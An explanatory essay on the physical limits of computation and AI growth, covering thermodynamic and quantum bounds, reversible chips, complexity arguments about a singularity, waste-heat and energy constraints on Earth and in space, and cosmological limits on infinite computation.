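Chips differ from one another by a factor of ten or more, but that is small compared with the gaps between chips and the physical limits, which range from 22 to nearly 33 orders of magnitude. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, estimate that all the world's computers together perform between 10²⁰ and 10²² operations a second. At the middle of that range, they would need about 300 billion years to perform as many operations as the ordinary-matter machine does in one second.

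Some of these bounds are better established than others. The Margolus-Levitin bound is a theorem of quantum mechanics. The speed limit for signals follows from relativity. The Landauer limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics, provided that the machine erases information and releases the heat into surroundings at a steady temperature. Physicists have proved a version of Bekenstein's bound for quantum fields where gravity is weak, but its general form relies on arguments about black holes. The figures of Gambini and colleagues depend on ideas about quantum gravity that no experiment has confirmed.

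Nobody knows how to approach 10⁵⁰ operations per second, so it would be a mistake to treat that limit as a target. Small quantum computers already flip bits as fast as the Margolus-Levitin bound allows for the energy in each flip, but nearly all their energy remains in the mass of their atoms. Nuclear bombs release a little of this kind of energy, but no engineer knows how to use that energy to compute, let alone how to compress a kilogram of matter into a black hole.

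The ordinary-matter figure is more realistic, since physicists have already stored bits on single nuclei, but scaling that up would be very hard. Lloyd notes that reading and rewriting just 10²³ bits one at a time, at 10¹² bits a second, would take thousands of years.

### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid it. Landauer considered this but gave up on the idea, because the machine would have to keep a record of every step and its memory would soon be full. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett showed that the computer could run the calculation forwards, copy the answer and then run the calculation backwards, which would return its working memory to its blank state without erasing anything.

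Reversible computing needs logic gates whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs and three outputs. It leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it therefore ends as the AND of the first two. Applying the gate again restores the original bits. Engineers can build any calculation out of such gates.

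Reversible computing takes extra time and memory. Running everything backwards doubles the time, though Bennett showed in 1989 that a little extra memory greatly reduces this. Copying the answer also takes blank memory, which is itself a resource, as Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) point out in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*. A learning machine with an endless supply could store facts about the world while releasing almost no heat, but if it has to clear and reuse its memory, the Landauer limit applies again. Lloyd and Reilly put the training data of large language models at up to 10¹⁵ bits, and erasing that many bits at room temperature has to release only about three millionths of a joule.

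Speed matters more in practice, because a wire heats up more when its voltage changes faster. In 2022 Hannah Earley, then at the University of Cambridge, calculated how the heat from a reversible computer falls as it slows down. In the simplest case, the heat per operation is proportional to the speed, so a hundred chips running at a hundredth of the speed do the same work as one fast chip while giving off a hundredth of the heat. This suits AI, which already splits its calculations among many processors, but the extra chips cost money. A reversible computer that makes ε errors a second must also release at least εkT ln 2 watts of heat to remove them.

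Earley and Michael Frank, who worked on reversible chips at MIT in the 1990s, now develop them at Vaire Computing. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, their test chip, Ice River, used about 30 percent less energy in August 2025 than a regular chip doing the same calculation. The chip combines reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that raises and lowers the voltage gradually and recovers part of the energy.

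That saving is real but much smaller than the theoretical estimates of up to 4,000-fold that FirstPrinciples reports. Earley told eeNews Europe that the logic on Vaire's first chip was also deliberately simple, consisting of adders and shift registers, which move bits along a row. t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (September 2026) still called the company's component promising and said more demonstrators had to follow. Vaire hopes to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028.

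Laboratory experiments on single bits have come much closer to the Landauer limit. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) used a vortex, a tiny whirl of current, in a superconducting niobium film at 4.2 kelvin. The vortex can sit in either of two neighbouring low-energy positions, which could stand for 0 and 1. The researchers pushed it back and forth with an alternating current and used a magnetic sensor to measure how far its motion lagged behind the push. From this lag they calculated the energy lost in each cycle. The lowest loss, reached with a strong, slow push, was about four times the Landauer limit at that temperature.

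Pushing a bit back and forth doesn't erase it, though. Fridman and colleagues only simulated erasure, and found that it would dissipate less than ten times the limit. Cooling also takes energy, and Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, notes that this considerably reduces the claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. Even a perfect refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4.2 kelvin to room temperature. Adding that work to the heat from the vortex brings the total to four times the room-temperature limit. A refrigerator on Earth therefore can't lower the total energy needed to erase a bit, although naturally cold surroundings can.

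### Problems that outgrow any computer

Some limits hardly change however much computing power is available. Suppose a problem consists of n yes-or-no choices, and the only way to solve it is to try every combination. There are 2ⁿ combinations, so each extra choice doubles the work. If testing a combination took only one operation, a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second could solve a problem with 74 choices in a year. Lloyd's ultimate laptop could solve one with 193 in the same time. Lloyd and Reilly calculate that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations so far, which would be enough for 398 choices.

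AI researcher Toby Walsh bases his "computational complexity" argument on this in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He argues that even exponential growth in performance brings only slow progress on problems whose difficulty grows at least as fast. In the example above, a computer whose speed doubled every two years could handle one more choice every two years.

The argument is correct for exhaustive search, but intelligence largely consists of avoiding it. Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are around 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess, so playing through them all would take all the computation the universe could have done so far. Chess programs beat every human player without doing this. Walsh acknowledges that complexity results are mostly about the worst case and that AI relies on rules of thumb, but he replies that some problems are hard even to approximate well. That is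 probably true, although many of these results depend on the unproven assumption that P differs from NP, meaning roughly that some problems are much harder to solve than their answers are to check.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answers that most such limits apply only to present models of computing and that quantum computers, for example, would avoid them. This overstates what quantum computers can do. For a search with no structure to exploit, the best possible quantum method needs about the square root of the usual number of steps. With 10¹²⁰ steps, it could search every combination of about 800 yes-or-no choices instead of 400.

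Faster computers still can't solve undecidable problems. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on itself and does the opposite, stopping if the prediction is that it will run for ever and running for ever if the prediction is that it will stop. The predictor would be wrong about this program, so it can't exist. The proof holds for any speed and any amount of memory, though it might not apply to machines that finish infinitely many steps, if physics allowed them. Programs can still settle many individual cases, and Yampolskiy is right that a machine doesn't have to solve undecidable problems to count as superintelligent.

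Chaos also limits prediction, because small errors in the starting data grow exponentially in a chaotic system. If they double every two days, a forecast that reaches 20 days further needs starting data about 1,000 times as accurate, and one that reaches 80 days further needs data about a trillion times as accurate. A faster computer can make better use of the measurements, but it can't make the measurements themselves more accurate. A superintelligence might be no better than a good human forecaster at predicting whether it will rain on a particular street a year from now.

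### Whether intelligence has a ceiling

Walsh also argues more generally that intelligence itself may have a limit. Any thinking machine has to obey physical laws, and complex systems may have limits of their own. His example is Dunbar's number, an estimate from primate brain and group sizes that humans can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Walsh concedes that there is no reason to think human intelligence is close to any such limit, but he sees no more reason to think it is far below one.

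Yampolskiy had himself made much the same case against runaway self-improvement, citing the bounds of Bremermann, Bekenstein and Lloyd. He replies that these limits may be too distant to affect how an intelligence explosion would look to us. He also suggests that physical constants might change over time and lift the limits. This point is much weaker, because no measurement has established such a change.

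The hardware estimates support Yampolskiy. Lloyd and Reilly estimate that the brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, counting each firing of a neuron or synapse as one operation. A kilogram of ordinary matter could perform at least 10²² times as many. That comparison may be unfair because nobody can build such a computer. A stricter one limits a machine to the brain's 20 watts and excludes reversible logic. At room temperature, the Landauer limit would still allow this machine 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second, thousands to millions of times the estimate for the brain. A synapse firing isn't equivalent to erasing a bit, but the correction for that difference would have to be enormous to bring the brain near the limit.

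Dunbar's number doesn't support Walsh's argument much either. It is based on the finding that primates with larger brains tend to live in larger groups, which suggests that a larger brain raises the limit.

The case for a ceiling is stronger for particular tasks. Yampolskiy points out that researchers have solved checkers, so no machine, however intelligent, can play it better than a program that already plays perfectly. Most adults already play noughts and crosses perfectly. The best human chess players are well below the ceiling, since programs now play much better than they do. The ceiling for predicting chaotic systems may be low for humans and machines alike. So a superintelligence could be far better than humans at designing chips or proving theorems but barely better at forecasting next year's weather.

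None of this shows how much more capable a mind becomes with extra computation. A mind with a million times the brain's computing power might be much less than a million times as capable. In 2016 Walsh expected AI to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, and he argued only that no exponential runaway would follow.

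## The limits set by energy, heat and distance

Physics allows a single computer to run so much faster than today's hardware that other limits would probably be reached first. Computers turn the energy they use into heat, and a world full of them would have to get rid of that heat. Their owners could spread into space to find more energy, but no faster than light.

### How much room is left

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much further AI could grow before reaching such limits. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, calls this a rough research note and is not very confident in the result. The estimate is given in orders of magnitude of effective compute. Having ten times as many chips adds one order of magnitude, as does software that needs only a tenth of the computation for the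 same result.

| Source of growth | Steps in the estimate | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 5 to match human learning, then 4 to 10 more | 9 to 15 (midpoint 12) |
| Chip technology | From 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule | 6.5 (rounded to 6) |
| Chip production on Earth | 100 times AI's share of electricity, 3,000 times the energy | 5.5 (rounded to 5) |
| Chip production with the Sun's whole output | A further billionfold | 9 |

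Forethought estimates how much software could improve by comparing AI training with human learning. It puts a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses that training OpenAI's GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If a FLOP is equally useful in both, the model learns 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, which leaves room for software to improve by at least five orders of magnitude. Software might also learn far more efficiently than people, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and the brain's methods evolved through blind search under biological constraints.

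The research institute Epoch AI estimates that chips could become 200 times more energy-efficient within current technology. Beyond that, the Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. Forethought gets the figure in the table by assuming ten erasures per FLOP, and adds that reversible computing could be even more efficient.

The production estimate depends on electricity. Data centres use 1 to 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and AI accounts for 10 to 20 percent of that, so AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world total. World electricity use averages about 3.5 terawatts (a terawatt, or TW, is 10¹² watts), so data centres use roughly 35 to 50 gigawatts and AI uses roughly 4 to 10 gigawatts.

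Forethought then distinguishes three kinds of intelligence explosion by what AI has to improve to keep the feedback going:

- In a software intelligence explosion, better software is enough. The limit is about 12 orders of magnitude.
- In an AI-technology intelligence explosion, AI also has to design better chips, which raises the limit to about 18.
- In a full-stack intelligence explosion, AI and robots also have to build more chips. The limit is about 23 with energy captured on Earth and 32 with the Sun's whole output.

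If effective compute grew tenfold every year, it would take 12, 18, 23 or 32 years to reach these limits.

### How solid the numbers are

The GPT-6 figure came from assuming that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-6 came out in September 2026, but no public estimate of its training compute had appeared by October. If the true figure were 10²⁷, the midpoint for software would fall from 12 to 10.

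The human figure is just as uncertain. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second reaches 10²⁴ operations in about 30 years, but Lloyd and Reilly's range for the brain extends to 10¹⁸ a second. At the upper figure, the gap between GPT-6 and a person would be two orders of magnitude instead of five. The comparison also assumes that the trained model and the educated person are about equally capable. The extra 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for learning better than humans are a judgement about how good learning can get, not a result of any physical law, and the two ends of that range differ by a factor of a million.

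The chip estimate seems to rest more on physics, but its assumption of ten erasures per FLOP is generous. That figure counts little more than the bits lost between a calculation's two inputs and its one output. An ordinary multiplying circuit also discards bits at many of the thousand or so steps in between. With a thousand erasures per FLOP, the limit would be 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per joule, and the remaining room for improvement would shrink from 6.5 orders of magnitude to 4.5. The circuit's internal steps would already have to be largely reversible to get down to ten erasures per FLOP.

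The 3,000-fold increase in energy is easier to check. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, an average of 19 TW. Three thousand times that is 57,000 TW, a third of the sunlight that strikes the Earth. Perfect solar panels would have to cover a third of the planet to collect it, even if the air above them absorbed nothing.

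### The heat limit of the Earth

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so extra heat raises the temperature until the outflow matches the inflow again. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive the warming from this balance. In a slightly simpler notation, it is

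ΔT = T₀[(1 + q)^(1/4) − 1]

where T₀ is the average surface temperature, about 288 kelvin, and q is waste heat as a fraction of the sunlight the planet absorbs. The Earth absorbs about 121,000 TW, or 238 watts per square metre on average. Human energy use is 0.016 percent of that and warms the surface by about a hundredth of a degree. Balbi and Lingam put present waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the extra heating from greenhouse gases.

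Waste heat equal to 1 percent of absorbed sunlight (q = 0.01) would directly warm the Earth by about 0.7 °C. Producing that much heat would take about 1,210 TW, or 64 times present energy use. The formula leaves out the climate's response. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, so the eventual warming would be nearer 2 °C by standard estimates of climate sensitivity.

In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Thomas Murphy (2022) extrapolates energy use growing at 2.3 percent a year, which is close to the historical rate and amounts to a tenfold increase each century. The middle column of this table uses the same method, starting from 19 TW. The other columns assume growth of 1 percent and 30 percent a year. Some economists associate the 30 percent rate with full automation by AI.

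| Direct warming | Waste heat | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2.3% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 °C | 1,210 TW | 420 | 180 | 16 |
| 6 °C | 10,400 TW | 630 | 270 | 24 |
| 42 °C | 88,000 TW | 850 | 370 | 32 |

The last two rows are thresholds that Balbi and Lingam use. Rapid warming of 6 °C might be enough to collapse global biodiversity, according to ecological models they cite. At 42 °C of warming, the Earth could enter a "moist greenhouse" state and lose much of its water. They conclude that growth of 1 percent a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. Producing a tenth of the waste heat for the same benefit would delay every date in the table by only 230 years at 1 percent growth, 100 years at 2.3 percent and nine years at 30 percent.

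Murphy calculates that if the trend continued, energy use would exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 400 years, the Sun's whole output in 1,300 and the output of every star in the Milky Way 1,100 years after that, although light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. He uses this to show that the trend can't last, not as a forecast. Population growth and fossil fuels drove much of the past increase, energy growth has already weakened, and he thinks energy use is more likely to peak within decades. Energy use grew by 1.7 percent in 2025.

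Economic growth might still continue on a fixed supply of energy. Malani's *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* describes a long dispute in which natural scientists often stress finite resources while economists stress better productivity and substitutes. Murphy sides firmly with the scientists, partly because efficiency has limited room to improve. Electric motors are already 80 to 90 percent efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. If half the economy depended on physical resources when their supply stopped growing, and the economy then grew tenfold per century, that share would fall to 5 percent after 100 years and 0.5 percent after 200. Food and energy would become almost free, which Murphy considers absurd because one rich person could then buy the whole supply and raise the price.

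That argument is about measured income and doesn't apply well to AI. Computing is far less efficient than motors or lamps, and its efficiency could improve by four to six orders of magnitude before reaching the Landauer limit. Forethought estimates that 18 of the 23 orders of magnitude available on Earth come from better software and chips, which need no increase in energy use.

### Sunlight on the ground and power from elsewhere

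How much a power source heats the planet depends on where the energy would otherwise have gone. Coal, uranium and fusion add heat by releasing energy that would have stayed in the fuel. Power beamed down from satellites also adds heat, because it comes from sunlight that would have missed the Earth. A solar panel on the ground mostly uses light that would have warmed the ground anyway. Some of that energy leaves as electricity and becomes heat where people use it.

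Panels do add heat if they are darker than whatever they cover, since they absorb light that the planet would have reflected. For panels that absorb power P, Balbi and Lingam give the added heat as

Q = P(A − Aₛ)/(1 − Aₛ)

where A is the share of sunlight the planet reflects, about 0.3, and Aₛ is the share the panels reflect. With perfectly black panels, Q is 0.3P. If those panels also turned all the light into usable power, they would heat the planet less than a third as much as a fusion supply of the same size.

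Real panels do worse, by an amount that depends on their location. A typical panel converts about a fifth of the light into electricity. In a pale desert it might absorb an extra 30 percent of the light, or 1.5 units of added heat for every unit of electricity. Over dark water it would add very little heat.

This affects the estimate for chip production on Earth. By the same formulas, collecting 57,000 TW with perfect black panels would warm the surface by about 10 °C. Keeping the direct warming to 0.7 °C would limit such panels to about 4,000 TW, roughly 210 times present energy use instead of 3,000 times. The heat limit would therefore seriously constrain the planet's energy supply but lower Forethought's total only slightly, from 23 orders of magnitude to about 22.

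In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, an outlook published in March 2026, Zhu and Zhu give heat a much larger role. They argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, the Earth's capacity to shed heat will become AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades, ahead of data and capital. They sketch four paths. Without AI, the economy's energy use grows until it wrecks the biosphere. With AI, society first saves energy by running industry more efficiently. It can then keep the savings, reinvest them until total energy use returns to today's level, or expand AI until the planet is close to its limit. Zhu and Zhu favour a range around the reinvestment path.

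Zhu and Zhu don't quantify the limit, so their paper can't be used to estimate when AI would reach it. AI now draws at most about 10 gigawatts. If that doubled every year, it would reach 1,210 terawatts in 17 years, and the world would by then have built more than 60 times its present energy supply. Reaching the limit in the "coming decades" is possible on that assumption, but for most of that time, building enough power stations would probably be a harder problem than the limit itself.

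The energy savings that they hope will offset AI's heat are also limited. They point out, plausibly, that calculating better routes for ships would take far less energy than the ships would save. But all human activity uses only 19 TW, so eliminating all of it would offset less than 2 percent of the heat that would cause 0.7 °C of warming. Holding total energy use at today's level would limit AI much more tightly than physics does, although AI could still use up to a few thousand times its current power.

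### Computing in orbit and around the Sun

Moving computers off the planet avoids the Earth's heat limit. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites, gave SpaceX conditional permission to launch up to a million orbital data centres under a plan called Starmind. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* reports that each would generate up to 250 kilowatts from sunlight. SpaceX loses the licence if it has no Starmind satellite in operation by 25 November 2033. *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) gives November 2040 as the deadline for the whole constellation.

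A million such satellites would generate 250 gigawatts at their peak, five to seven times what all data centres draw now. That much power would transform the computing industry, but it is only 1.3 percent of the world's energy supply. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists concerns about collisions in orbit, the effects on the atmosphere of satellites burning up, and interference with astronomy.

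Computers are hard to cool in space, even though it is cold. Zhu and Zhu explain that a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can only radiate it. The Starmind design has 110 square metres of double-sided radiators. They could radiate about 150 kilowatts at 60 °C, but would need to be at about 100 °C to radiate the peak power of 250 kilowatts. Either the cooling system will run very hot or the computers will use much less than the peak power on average. Rocket launches also release heat on Earth, and a satellite has to work in orbit long enough to offset it.

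The Sun's output is 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which the Earth intercepts less than a billionth. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors to capture nearly all of its output, though nobody knows how to build anything of that size. If human energy use grew by 30 percent a year, it would reach the Sun's whole output in about 117 years.

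The collectors would have to radiate away all the energy they absorbed, and a complete shell of them at the Earth's distance from the Sun would settle at about 120 °C. To stay at 27 °C, the shell would have to be 1.7 times as far out. Such a swarm could hardly act as a single fast computer, because light takes about 17 minutes to cross a shell the size of the Earth's orbit, and in that time a three-gigahertz processor completes three trillion cycles.

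### Why distance turns fast growth into slow growth

Once a civilisation uses all the energy of its own star, it can find more only by reaching other stars. Suppose it expands in every direction at the speed of light, c, which is the best case. After t years its territory has a volume of

V = (4/3)π(ct)³

The volume of territory grows as the cube of time. Dividing its rate of increase by its size gives a growth rate of 3/t, where t is the time in years. Territory grows by 30 percent a year after 10 years, 2.3 percent after 130 years, 1 percent after 300 years and 0.1 percent after 3,000 years.

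Slower ships wouldn't change these percentages. Travelling at half the speed of light cuts the volume to an eighth at every date, but the volume still grows as the cube of time. The formula overstates growth in the real galaxy because most of the galaxy's stars lie in a disc about 1,000 light years thick. An expanding sphere soon reaches the top and bottom of the disc, and from then on the number of stars within reach grows roughly as the square of time, a growth rate of 2/t a year.

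Exponential economic growth always overtakes the growth of territory eventually. An economy that grew by 1 percent a year from year 300 to year 1,000 would become about 1,060 times as large, while its territory would become only 37 times as large, so it would have to get 29 times as much out of every star. Expanding into space would still delay the limit by a long time, since several hundred thousand stars lie within 300 light years. But most of them are much dimmer than the Sun, so together they would add fewer than six orders of magnitude to the 32 in Forethought's estimate.

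The energy within reach is therefore finite on any given date, which matters for growth models that reach infinity. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) translates limits on power, cooling and bandwidth into ceilings on how fast an AI system can improve. In the simplest case, every unit of improvement requires some minimum number of bit erasures. A fixed power supply then allows only so many units a year, so capability can grow at most linearly. The assumed minimum may not hold, because a clever software change might improve a system greatly while using almost no energy. A cap on power guarantees safety only if someone can show that such changes run out.

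### Whether the limits are too distant to matter

The economists Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, consider whether physical limits would prevent "explosive growth", which they define as world output rising by at least 30 percent in a year. They think this very unlikely this century, because humans use only about 0.01 percent of the energy that reaches the Earth from the Sun. (Elsewhere in the paper they give figures in watts that imply 0.1 percent, but 19 TW out of 174,000 supports the smaller number.)

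They also estimate that the laws of physics would allow 10⁴⁰ FLOP a year on Earth. At 10²³ FLOP a year for each simulated brain, that is enough for 10¹⁷ virtual workers, or about ten million for every living person. If every worker also needed as much energy as a person uses today, the workforce could still grow by three or four orders of magnitude.

The estimate of 10⁴⁰ FLOP depends heavily on better chips. At today's 10¹³ FLOP per joule, it would take about 180 times the sunlight that strikes the Earth. Doing it with 1,210 TW would require chips about 26,000 times as efficient, which is barely possible if each FLOP erases a thousand bits. The smaller estimate, with today's energy use per worker, is limited by heat instead. Even an increase of three orders of magnitude would require 19,000 TW, which would directly warm the surface by about 11 °C if it came from fusion and about 3 °C if it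 came from perfect black panels.

Erdil and Besiroglu are right that none of this would stop explosive growth from starting. Output could grow a hundredfold before energy use became a severe climate problem, provided that most of the power came from ground-based solar or that energy use grew more slowly than output. They give a similar figure for land, since built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land.

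But growth of 30 percent a year would quickly use up even an enormous amount of room. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes less than 18 years and a ten-thousandfold increase takes 35. If energy use kept pace with output, explosive growth that began in 2040 would cause 0.7 °C of direct warming from fusion by about 2056 and 6 °C by 2064. Physical limits could thus end explosive growth within one person's working life, even if they didn't slow its start, unless the economy came to produce much more with each joule or moved its heaviest energy use off the planet.

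## Whether physics allows unlimited computation

Limits on speed and power don't determine whether computation must eventually end. A computer that performs one operation a century will perform infinitely many if it runs forever, and one that keeps getting faster could in principle finish infinitely many within a second. Physicists have worked out versions of both, each based on premises they can check through theory or observation.

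### Thinking ever more slowly

Freeman Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, argued that a civilisation could think for ever on a finite supply of energy. He needed four premises:

1. A mind depends on the structure of its parts, not on their material.
2. A copy of a mind that runs at a fraction of the original's temperature thinks at the same fraction of its speed and has the same experiences.
3. The universe keeps expanding and cooling towards absolute zero.
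4. Matter lasts for ever.

The second premise, which nobody can yet test, makes cold thought cheap. A mind at half the temperature thinks half as fast, and each thought also releases half as much heat. A society therefore uses power in proportion to the square of its temperature:

P = kfQT²

Here T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and Q is the number of bits the society processes in each moment of consciousness. The constant f is chosen so that each moment lasts one second at 300 kelvin. Dyson estimated Q at 10²³ for one person and 10³³ for humanity.

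Cooling alone isn't enough, because the society also has to get rid of its heat. The most that a radiator with a fixed number of electrons can emit falls as T³, faster than heat production does, so a very cold society would produce more heat than it could radiate and would warm up. Dyson's solution is hibernation, in which the society thinks for a while and then sleeps while its radiator sheds the accumulated heat. In his example, the temperature and the fraction of time spent awake both fall as t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe. The rate of thought then falls as t^(−3/4), slowly enough that total thought is infinite, while power falls as t^(−9/8), fast enough that total energy use is finite.

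When the universe is 100 million times its present age, this society has cooled to 0.3 kelvin and is awake a thousandth of the time. It has had about 400 times as many moments of consciousness as there were seconds between the Big Bang and today, and the total never stops growing. Dyson calculated that a society as complex as humanity would need about as much energy to survive forever as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

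Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, replied that the scheme fails in any expanding universe. The sleeping society needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break with nobody awake to repair it. A finite memory fills up, so the society has to erase old records, and each erasure uses energy. Reversible computing would avoid this only by reshuffling the same data forever, which they don't count as life. Under quantum mechanics, any finite system of fixed size also has a smallest energy step. Once the temperature is far below that step, the system can no longer change its state.

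In *Is Life Analog or Digital?* (2001), Dyson conceded that digital life would freeze, because it stores information in discrete states with fixed energy gaps, but argued that analogue life could survive. His example is the Black Cloud from Fred Hoyle's science fiction novel, a mass of dust grains that interact through electric and magnetic forces. The cloud expands as it cools, and it never freezes because the number of quantum states open to each grain grows as the 3/2 power of the cloud's size. When the cloud is four times as wide, each grain has eight times as many states.

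This answers the freezing argument, at least in outline. The essay doesn't deal with the alarm clock, though, and Dyson's cloud must be able to expand and cool without limit.

### What accelerating expansion does to the scheme

In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which physicists attribute to dark energy. In the simplest model, dark energy is a cosmological constant, so its density never changes. Distances eventually grow exponentially, and light from anything beyond a certain horizon can never reach us. Krauss and Starkman estimate that everything outside our local supercluster of galaxies will have become unobservable in a little more than two trillion years.

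The horizon also gives off faint radiation, like a black hole, at about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. No mind can stay colder than this without using energy for refrigeration. Each thought therefore requires a minimum amount of energy, and a finite supply allows only finitely many thoughts. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites Dyson himself as concluding in 2004 that his scheme doesn't work if the acceleration continues.

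Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, turned the same reasoning into a number in 2004. They imagine a civilisation that sends out machines at nearly the speed of light to convert all the matter they reach into radiation and beam it home. Nothing comes back from machines that go more than halfway to the horizon, so only an eighth of the volume is within reach. The expansion then stretches the returning radiation until it has lost, on average, seven-eighths of its energy. That leaves at most 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. Dividing this by the Landauer limit at the horizon's temperature gives the most information that the civilisation could ever process:

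3.5 × 10⁶⁷ J / (kT ln 2) ≈ 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits

Computing on the spot and sending home only the results would yield about a sixth as much, because distant computers lose contact too soon.

From this bound they conclude that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years. They don't show the calculation, but 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ is about 2³⁹⁹, and 399 doublings from a single bit, at 18 months each, take 599 years. If today's computers together perform 10²¹ operations a second, about 300 doublings remain, which would take 450 years at 18 months each or 600 at two years.

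Computation could not keep doubling for even 450 years, because most of the energy would still be billions of light years away. In 230 years, a civilisation could bring back energy from at most 115 light years away, a region with roughly 25,000 stars. Converting all of those stars to energy and computing at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of today's background radiation, would allow about 10⁷⁴ bit erasures. Computation that doubled every 18 months would use those up in about 230 years.

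The bound also depends on the assumption that processing a bit takes as much energy as erasing one. A reversible computer could perform far more than 10¹²⁰ operations on the same energy, but it couldn't perform infinitely many different ones. A finite memory has finitely many states, so a machine that ran forever would eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself. Any steady rate of errors would also use up its energy.

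### Infinite thought in a collapsing universe

The physicist Frank Tipler proposed a very different route in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). If the universe stopped expanding and collapsed, it would grow hotter without limit, and Tipler argued that life could use the collapse to process an infinite amount of information before the end. He named the final state the Omega Point. His proposal needs:

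1. a universe that eventually collapses;
2. life that spreads through all of it and steers the collapse so that no region loses contact with the others;
3. a collapse that runs faster in some directions than in others, which creates temperature differences that supply unlimited energy;
4. a form of life that can think at any temperature, however high.

Dyson had already concluded in 1979 that a collapsing universe couldn't contain infinite thought. In a uniform collapse, the background temperature rises as τ^(−2/3), where τ is the time left. If thought speeds up in proportion, the total amount of thought is still finite. If life makes itself hotter than its surroundings, so that its temperature rises as 1/τ, the total becomes infinite, but so does the energy required, and Dyson took this to rule the option out. Tipler's third condition is meant to supply that energy.

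Even then, nearly all the thinking would have to happen at the end. If the temperature is proportional to 1/τ, where τ is the time remaining, each tenfold cut in τ brings the same amount of thought. There are 43 such portions between one second and 10⁻⁴³ seconds before the end. The infinitely many others that the Omega Point requires would all fall within that final instant, when gravity and quantum effects are both so strong that no established theory covers them.

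Accelerating expansion ruled out the first condition, because a universe like ours with a cosmological constant never collapses. Tipler later suggested that advanced life would convert so much ordinary matter into energy that the energy of empty space would fall, allowing a collapse after all. No observation supports this. His case relies heavily on the claim, which few physicists accept, that the laws of physics would otherwise contradict one another.

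### Whether dark energy is fading

The measurements that count against Dyson and Tipler have become less certain since 2024. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey that maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, has found signs that dark energy is weakening. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is always −1 for a cosmological constant. They usually test for change with the formula

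w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

where a is the size of the universe relative to today, w₀ is the present value and wₐ measures the change.

DESI's first-year data, combined with the cosmic microwave background, differed from a cosmological constant by 2.6 standard deviations, according to Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*. With three years of data the difference grew to 3.1, or to between 2.8 and 4.2 depending on which set of supernovae was included. Physicists usually require 5 before claiming a discovery. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) reports a difference of 2.2 standard deviations using only six years of observations from a separate project, the Dark Energy Survey, and 3.0 when DESI and the microwave background are added. The paper describes this as support for a "weak preference" for changing dark energy.

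Experts disagree about how seriously to take the evidence that dark energy is fading. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced". The cosmologist George Efstathiou, told that the odds of a fluke are 1 in 50,000, says his confidence that DESI's interpretation is wrong is higher than that. DESI's full five-year analysis should appear in 2027.

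If the signal is real, it helps Dyson's argument more than Tipler's. The best fit from Abbott and colleagues has w₀ = −0.82 and wₐ = −0.63. If that fit is extended into the future, dark energy stops driving the acceleration when distances are about 1.8 times what they are now. The expansion would then slow down, and the permanent horizon would disappear, along with its minimum temperature and the limit of 10¹²⁰ bits. Dyson's third premise would hold again, but the problems with the alarm clock and the erasures would remain.

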